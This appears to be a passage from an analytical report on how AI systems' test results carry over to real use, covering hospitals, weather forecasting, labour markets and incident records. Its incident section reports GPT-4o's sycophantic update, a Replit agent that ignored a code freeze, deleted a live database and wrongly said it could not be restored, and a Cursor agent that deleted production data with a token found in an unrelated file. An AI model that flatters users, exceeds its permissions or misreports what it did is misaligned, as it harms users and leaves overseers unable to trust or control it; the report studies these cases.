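The kinds of task people delegate have changed over time, so the success rates cannot show whether the ratio is constant or growing. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks.

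Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for researchers giving agents harder tasks over time. Researchers who once gave an agent four-hour tasks with complete instructions may now describe four-hour tasks in one line. If so, the later tasks are harder, and agents have improved faster than the success rates indicate.

Researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about delegation could explain part of the rise in agents' success. For example, if monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, grew from 20% to 50% of tasks and the rest were inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any change in the agents.

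Working conditions at OpenAI also changed during the June-to-October period on which Naam bases his claim of a growing gap. From 7 August, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in higher-security research environments because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. If this restricted the tools agents could use or led researchers to choose weaker models, agents' success at work would have risen more slowly for reasons that METR's tests would not capture.

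The records are good evidence of a large gap between laboratory and workplace performance, and the rise in the 50% horizon is substantial. They are much weaker evidence that the gap is growing. The doubling time of 5 months at work is longer than METR's 3.6 months, but either a fixed share of impossible tasks or a modest increase in the difficulty of delegated work could account for the whole difference.

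An AI company could measure how much its agents have improved on real work by sending a random sample of its researchers' requests to both an old and a new agent, with the same starting files and instructions. Delegation habits would affect both agents equally, so any difference in success would come from the agents. Repeating the test every few months would give a rate of improvement. Researchers could keep using the newest agent while the old one attempted the same task in the background, which would avoid the problem that led developers to leave METR's trial.

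## Results in hospitals, weather forecasting and the wider economy

AI companies' records describe expert users who chose which tasks to delegate. Hospitals and weather services use AI on whichever patients and storms come along, and they often learn later who was ill or where the storm went, so researchers can compare a developer's stated accuracy with what happened. Economic statistics cover far more people, but researchers can learn less from them about any one system.

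### A sepsis alarm that fell short

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. The model is a statistical formula, not a language model, and regularly updates each patient's risk score from their record. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5.

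Hundreds of hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They found an AUC of 0.63. About 70 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 180 and was right in about 22 of those, so it missed two-thirds of the cases, and staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. It also added little to what clinicians already knew, identifying only 7% of the sepsis patients they had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

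The two AUC figures differ mainly because the researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently, rather than because of a distribution shift between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which does not help the doctor. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, of the Michigan team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful.

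Epic released a rewritten sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. This time the results roughly matched the developer's figures, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

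All four health systems had tuned the new model first, so the result may not apply to hospitals that skip this step. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied greatly; it was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available.

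A model with a good AUC can still produce alerts that are hard to work with. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that a new model had an AUC of 0.86 when counting each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when counting every prediction separately. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, so the lower figure is closer to their experience.

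By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not examine whether the new alerts saved lives.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI system for reading mammograms in the national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the scans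 that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

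The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. This is a stricter test than counting the cancers found at screening, because some of those grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. Finding more of these harmless cancers with AI would not reduce the number of interval cancers.

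The AusDoc headline overstates the evidence on this point. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The difference is about 11 women out of almost 53,000 in each group and could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 meets that goal. The trial therefore gives good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing more cancers. It does not establish that they miss fewer, although the higher share of cancers found at screening suggests that they do.

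The system had a narrower job than most language models. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms. It analyzed the same kind of image in use. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so an AI error alone did not decide a woman's result.

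### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work during visits. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review it in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must read it but can overrule it.

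*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had assigned to half of the clinicians at random. Independent doctors reviewing a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the reviewers did not know which clinicians had used AI.

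In the first month, the tool cut treatment errors by only about 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that responses were arriving too late to be useful, a problem that had not appeared in testing because fewer people had used the system at once. Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so these gains came from changes in how Penda used it.

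A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients recovered better with AI in a randomised trial of 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in the same network. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. However, the two groups had a different mix of clinics, and one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group but 401 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

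Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's records. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the figure for treatment plans was similar. Better records may not lead to better recoveries, because reviewers see what a clinician wrote, and a tool that prompts for missing details can improve the note without changing the treatment. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked for this at two Nigerian clinics by having a doctor examine the same patients and by using laboratory tests.

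The trial also had little room to show an improvement, because about 98% of patients recovered without treatment failure even when their clinician had no AI. The researchers report that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital admissions, would take an estimated sample of more than 100,000 patients. Clinicians also did not always follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% in full and 57.3% in part. In the British trial of medical chatbots, too, much of the model's knowledge did not reach the final decision.

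### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has done at least as well in use as its developers' tests suggested. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. The center's review of that season found that its official track forecasts beat most models, but that DeepMind's was slightly better at short range. DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, for the season up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, according to figures compiled by a former branch chief at the center.

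If forecast error grew in proportion to lead time, a five-day forecast with 30% less error would be as accurate as an ordinary forecast for three and a half days ahead, a gain of a day and a half. If error grows faster than that, the gain is closer to one day. In both cases, the 2026 result is at least roughly in line with the promised extra day. The comparison was also more demanding, because the center's forecasters could see DeepMind's output before issuing their own forecasts.

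Few of the storms behind the 30% figure were in the Atlantic, where the first hurricane, Isaias, did not form until October. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) gives a final count of ten named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific. But the model also did well on Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's forecasts made three days ahead were within a few hours of the actual landfall, while two leading physics-based systems placed it too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

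Several features of hurricane track forecasting make the transfer from testing to real use easy. The model receives the same kind of data and has to produce the same output in both. Within days, forecasters can measure the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions, and they can do this for every storm, including those where the model failed. Hurricanes also do not react to forecasts, whereas customers may change their behaviour to exploit an AI shopkeeper.

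Even in weather forecasting, good results on one measure do not guarantee good results on another. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but was "a total flop" at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple forecast based on past averages. Because the error was so easy to see, the centre could introduce a correction in August 2026 that would have cut the intensity error on the previous year's storms to a third. DeepMind's advantage was also in tracks, and its intensity forecasts were only about as good as the official ones.

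Average error also doesn't measure consistency. Lowry describes how DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, were the most accurate overall but changed sharply from one run to the next. The National Hurricane Center accepts some loss of accuracy to avoid such jumps, because officials who have to order evacuations need a steady forecast. A model can therefore have a lower average error than the official forecast and still be less useful for some decisions.

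The evidence that forecasters themselves have benefited is less direct. In the eastern Pacific, the center's official track errors in 2025 were 15 to 30% below the previous five-year average, according to CIRA, a weather research institute in Colorado. That was the first season with DeepMind's model, but more predictable storms and other improvements could also have helped.

### Jobs, hours and pay

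Hospitals and forecasters can check each of an AI system's predictions against what happened. Researchers studying the whole economy have to look for changes in pay, working hours and output, which AI affects only indirectly.

In the most detailed early study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers and accountants, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed after chatbots arrived for workers who did and didn't use them, and for workers whose employers did and didn't encourage their use. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

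Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, or roughly an hour a week. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7% of such gains reached workers' pay. Multiplying the two gives a rise in earnings of at most about 0.2%, too small for the study to detect. The study's finding of no effect on pay is therefore consistent with the reported time savings. Workers may have overestimated those savings, since developers in METR's study believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

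Surveys of companies found similar results for a slightly later period. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These answers are opinions, and few firms measure productivity well enough to notice a change of 1%. Executives who used AI themselves averaged only about an hour and a half of use a week, so many may not know how much their staff gain from it.

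Averages can also hide effects on particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. Studies that follow people who already have jobs could miss a fall in hiring like this. The paper controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, but young programmers also faced the end of a hiring boom, so AI may not account for the entire decline.

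None of these studies tested the models of late 2026. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, when agents could do little work without help. The surveys are good evidence that widespread use of early chatbots did not quickly change pay or hours, but only weak evidence of how agents affect the economy now.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, news reports spread the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

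The report's own figures do not support the usual claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. For AI tools built for a specific business task, 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. The 95% therefore includes all the organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, a failure rate of 75%. General-purpose chatbots did better. About 80% of organisations had explored them and about 40% had deployed them.

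Success also required a measurable financial effect about six months after the pilot. A tool that saved staff an hour a week but had no measurable financial effect would count as a failure, as would a project that took a year to produce one. The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. NANDA had an interest in the report's conclusions, because it develops infrastructure for AI agents and the report recommends adaptive agents as the remedy.

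The report is still some evidence that many companies found it hard to turn a promising demonstration into a working system, which fits Penda's experience with slow responses and ignored alerts. But it does not compare these pilots with those of other kinds of software, which also often fail. It also does not compare the tools' test scores with their results in use, so the 95% figure does not measure the transfer gap.

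### Revenue and slow statistics

The fast growth in AI companies' revenue, by contrast, is a sign of heavy use. Company statements and press reports put the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $30 billion at the end of 2025. By July 2026 it had reached the $100 billion that Todd counted, although some of the buyers are start-ups spending investors' funds.

AI revenue can grow rapidly while economic statistics stay flat. World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion in AI revenue is less than 0.1% of it. Even if customers gained three times what they paid, the benefit would be under 0.3% of output, which ordinary fluctuations would hide.

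The way statisticians measure output also delays the point at which gains from AI appear in productivity figures. When a law firm buys AI, the purchase counts as a business cost, so the firm's measured productivity rises only if it then produces more or uses fewer hours. If lawyers spend the saved time on more careful work for the same fee, the statistics may not change. Firms also have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they gain much, as factories did when they replaced steam engines with electric motors. Measured productivity first dips, because the statistics record the cost of reorganising but not the value of what the firm has learned, and rises later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

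However, a lag in the statistics cannot explain every disappointing result. If AI were already raising output substantially and the statistics were just slow, the firms that adopted it first should show gains before the rest. The Danish study found almost no such differences up to 2024. Repeating it with data from 2026 would be a much better test of whether higher scores have changed anything than waiting for national productivity figures.

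### Conditions for good transfer

In the medical and weather cases, whether test results carried over to real use depended more on what the developers had measured and how people used the output than on how advanced the model was. Epic's first model and DeepMind's hurricane model both had good test results, but only DeepMind had tested how well its model predicted what users needed to know.

| Case | What the evidence measured | What users needed | How soon they can check | Result |
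|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Sepsis that doctors had already treated and billed | Sepsis that doctors had not yet noticed | After a review of many records | Much worse than promised |
| Epic's second model | Sepsis by a clinical definition | Few false alarms as well | After a review of many records | Accuracy as promised, but many false alarms |
| MASAI | Cancers found and missed | The same | Up to two years | Benefit held |
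| AI Consult | Quality of records | Healthier patients | Two weeks or more | Better records, no clear effect on recovery |
| DeepMind hurricane tracks | Distance from the storm's true position | Mostly the same | Days | As good as promised or better |

Quick feedback limits how long a bad model stays in use, although it does not make the model accurate. The European Centre could see its intensity errors after one season. Hospitals had no comparable signal from the first sepsis model, because a missed case looks the same in the records whether or not an alarm should have sounded. MASAI shows that a model can still transfer well when feedback is slow, if someone runs a trial and waits for the results.

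Most office work resembles the Kenyan clinics more than hurricane forecasting. A reader can judge a report or a plan right away, but may never learn whether it led to a better decision. A buyer can still create some of the missing conditions by first running a system on its own cases without showing staff the output. Penda did this with its control group, logging the alerts that clinicians would have seen. This method measures how often a system would be right under local conditions, but not whether people will follow its advice.

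## Incident reports: systems that passed their tests and failed in use

A trial run on a company's own cases can miss failures that are rare or that nobody thought to look for. Incident reports cover some of these, because they start from harm that somebody noticed. A good report can show step by step how a failure happened, and a single case proves that the failure is possible. Incident reports can't show how often a failure happens, because nobody reports the uses in which nothing went wrong.

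### How databases collect incidents

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. The public and experts submit articles, and editors group them into numbered incidents. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026.

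The OECD's total is about eleven times as large, partly because software can sift far more news than editors can. The total also includes hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but have not yet. One entry from September is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI threats.

Neither total is a count of tested systems that failed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, labels 51% of the incidents as intentional. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. A deepfake that fools its victim has worked as its user intended, so it provides little evidence about the transfer gap.

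Growth in the totals is also hard to interpret, because the count depends on where editors look as well as on what goes wrong. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024. The database's editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July. But many of these events were old. Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed, and the later batch included a cluster from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026).

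Even a true rise in incidents could reflect wider use of AI rather than less reliable systems. If incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, incidents per use fall by a quarter. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although news coverage is a poor measure of use. The AI Incident Database groups similar incidents involving the same system under the first report, so a failure that happens a hundred times may count once. A failure that a company quietly fixes may go unrecorded unless a law requires the company to report it.

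The entries themselves can be wrong. The OECD's summaries of individual incidents are AI-generated. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although the customer got the data back. The AI Incident Database is more careful, and its entry on the same case, *Incident 1152*, uses words such as "reportedly" and "alleged". But the five press reports behind that entry draw largely on one customer's social media posts, so they are not independent confirmations. Accounts by the people involved and by official investigators are better evidence, though both groups may have reasons to shift the blame.

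### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Its offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of real users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI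 released the update despite the testers' unease because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B test had the same weakness as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests also use thumbs ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. If people tend to approve of flattery, the same bias raises both the model's reward in training and its result in the test. Involving real users usually makes a test more realistic, but here their ratings were not an independent check on sycophancy.

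The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the old model could not reverse anything people had done on the updated model's advice, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update had harmed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and promised that signs of bad behaviour could block a release even when A/B results look good.

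### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He was impressed at first, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had built a prototype within hours. On 18 July the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told it not to change anything.

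According to SaaStr, the test version of the app shared a database with the live version, which Lemkin had not realised. When the agent got empty results from the database, it responded with destructive commands. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and by 19 July it had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback would reverse database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks.

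Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge an agent that claimed to have destroyed his data.

A similar failure hit PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, on Friday 24 April 2026. The founder's account is Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tests. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. To do so, it sent a command to Railway, the company's hosting provider,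 using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the backups too.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway did have separate disaster backups off-site. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

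The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's account, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for an answer when he wrote his post. In both deletion cases, the customer published the first reports before recovery was complete, so those reports overstated the lasting damage.

Crane says that Railway's tokens all had full permissions and that nothing warned him of this. In Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway replies that it did offer narrower tokens, but concedes that its process made it easy to create one with too many permissions. Railway also admits that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, while the API that the agent used deleted data immediately. It has since added the same delay to the API.

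Railway's chief executive told Crane that such a deletion should not be possible and added, "We have evals for this." Railway continuously tests its own agent, which holds destructive changes for a person to review. If he meant those tests, a good result would not have applied to Cursor's agent, which took a less safe route by going straight to the programming interface.

Both agents wrote apologies when their users questioned them. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Cursor's listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. The list is useful because others can compare it with the agent's instructions and actions. The explanation of motives is much weaker evidence, because a language model asked why it acted will produce a plausible answer that may not describe the process that led to the action.

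### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated systems caused sudden, expensive failures long before language models existed. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sent orders to exchanges, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The router was ordinary software that followed rules its programmers had written.

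The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure of Knight Capital's order router in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades and signaled the function to stop, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused a switch that had once activated the old function. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

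Seven servers handled orders correctly on 1 August. On the eighth server, the switch started the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that they had been filled. The router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they did not normally read such messages. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. The account's $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Staff took time to find the source of the trades, and the firm had no procedure for disconnecting the router. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those as well.

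By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. Closing them produced the loss. The SEC (2013) later fined the firm $12 million for inadequate safeguards.

The case shows that a test result applies only to the version tested, installed as it was for the test. It also shows that noticing a failure is not enough if nobody knows how to stop it.

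### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths. Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children, according to Egypt Independent.

The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the system identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says it can cut planning from hours or days to minutes.

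Air Force Times cites Pentagon test data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These tests measured object recognition, but the problem at Minab was establishing whether a building that had once belonged to a military base still did.

The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed new public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as a military target when they reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

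Several explanations have emerged, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to the software:

| Explanation | Evidence reported | Possible role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence | The target record had not changed with the building | None needed |
| A missed warning | An analyst noted the changes in 2019, in a system not linked to the main database | None needed |
| Over-reliance on Maven | Some staff expected it to flag outdated information | People trusted it to make a check that it did not make |
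| A recommendation by Maven | Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site | It put the site forward, using existing records |

The details of the warning and of the staff's expectations come from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports. In the summary, Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence. Staff at Central Command and Palantir therefore seem to have had different ideas of what the software was supposed to do. The Bloomberg report comes from EconoTimes, which also quotes retired general David Petraeus as saying he believes a human made the final decision.

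These explanations can all be true at once, but headlines often give only one. Semafor's headline blames humans, not AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, emphasizes AI in its account of a Bloomberg investigation that also listed outdated images and staffing cuts. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states as fact that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack.

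The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure alone does not show whether the school was one of them.

Some Pentagon officials knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to 凤凰网. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reports, and an official attributed the later delay to a need for further examination. EconoTimes reported on 23 October that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a slower, manual process would have caught the error. Planners working by hand from the same record might well have chosen the same building,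 though they would have had more time to look at a recent photograph.

### Separating a transfer gap from other causes

The transfer gap explains an incident only if test results misled people about what the system would do. A useful check is to ask which of these would have prevented the harm: a better test, tighter permissions or more accurate data.

| Case | When people noticed | When it stopped | What they could undo | Main cause |
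|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About three days after release began | After about five days | The update, but not its effects on users | Tests that did not measure sycophancy |
| Replit | Within about a day | When the deletion finished | The deletion | Shared database and disobeyed instructions |
| PocketOS | Within 10 minutes | After 9 seconds | The deletion, about three days later | Powerful token and a wrong guess by the agent |
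| Knight Capital | At the market's opening | After 45 minutes | The positions, at a loss of over $460 million | Faulty installation and no automatic stop |
| Minab | Within hours | No chance to stop it | Nothing | Outdated records; AI's share disputed |

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a transfer gap. The model did well on several kinds of test that OpenAI ran, but was then sycophantic in use, which a test for sycophancy might have revealed. Comments from human testers had, however, given OpenAI a reason to wait. Nobody had given the model excessive access or wrong data.

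Both deletions involved a transfer gap and careless permissions. An agent's ability to finish long programming tasks was little evidence that it would obey a freeze or leave a stray token alone. But neither agent could have deleted live data without access to it. Crane stresses that he used a leading model with explicit safety rules, as vendors recommend, so good test results may have made him more confident. They do not explain why the token was within the agent's reach, since he did not know how powerful it was.

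Permissions are usually the easier part to fix. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful deletion once in every 10,000 tasks, and a company gives it 100 tasks a day. The company can expect an attempt about every 100 days, or about every 1,000 days if the agent is ten times as reliable. If the agent's token cannot delete live data, the attempt fails in either case. But an agent restricted enough to do no harm often can't do much useful work. Access rules also don't prevent failures in what a model says, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

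Bad data needs a different remedy, because even a perfectly accurate system for reading target records would have reported that the school was a military building if the record listed it as one, as it did here. Over-reliance would be closer to a transfer gap if staff assumed that Maven checked for old information because they had seen it do well at other jobs, but the public reports do not show why they assumed this.

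An incident can also involve AI without depending on it. Suppose thieves spend months preparing to rob a company, and one of their many steps is to hijack an AI tool the company uses. An incident database could accurately list the theft as an AI incident, but the label would not show whether the thieves would have succeeded without hijacking it.

Companies can turn an incident into a new test or safeguard, as OpenAI, Replit and Railway did, but they may fix only the failure they have just seen. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday. Knight restricted the system involved and added a check of the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

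## How quickly incidents grow and how quickly institutions respond

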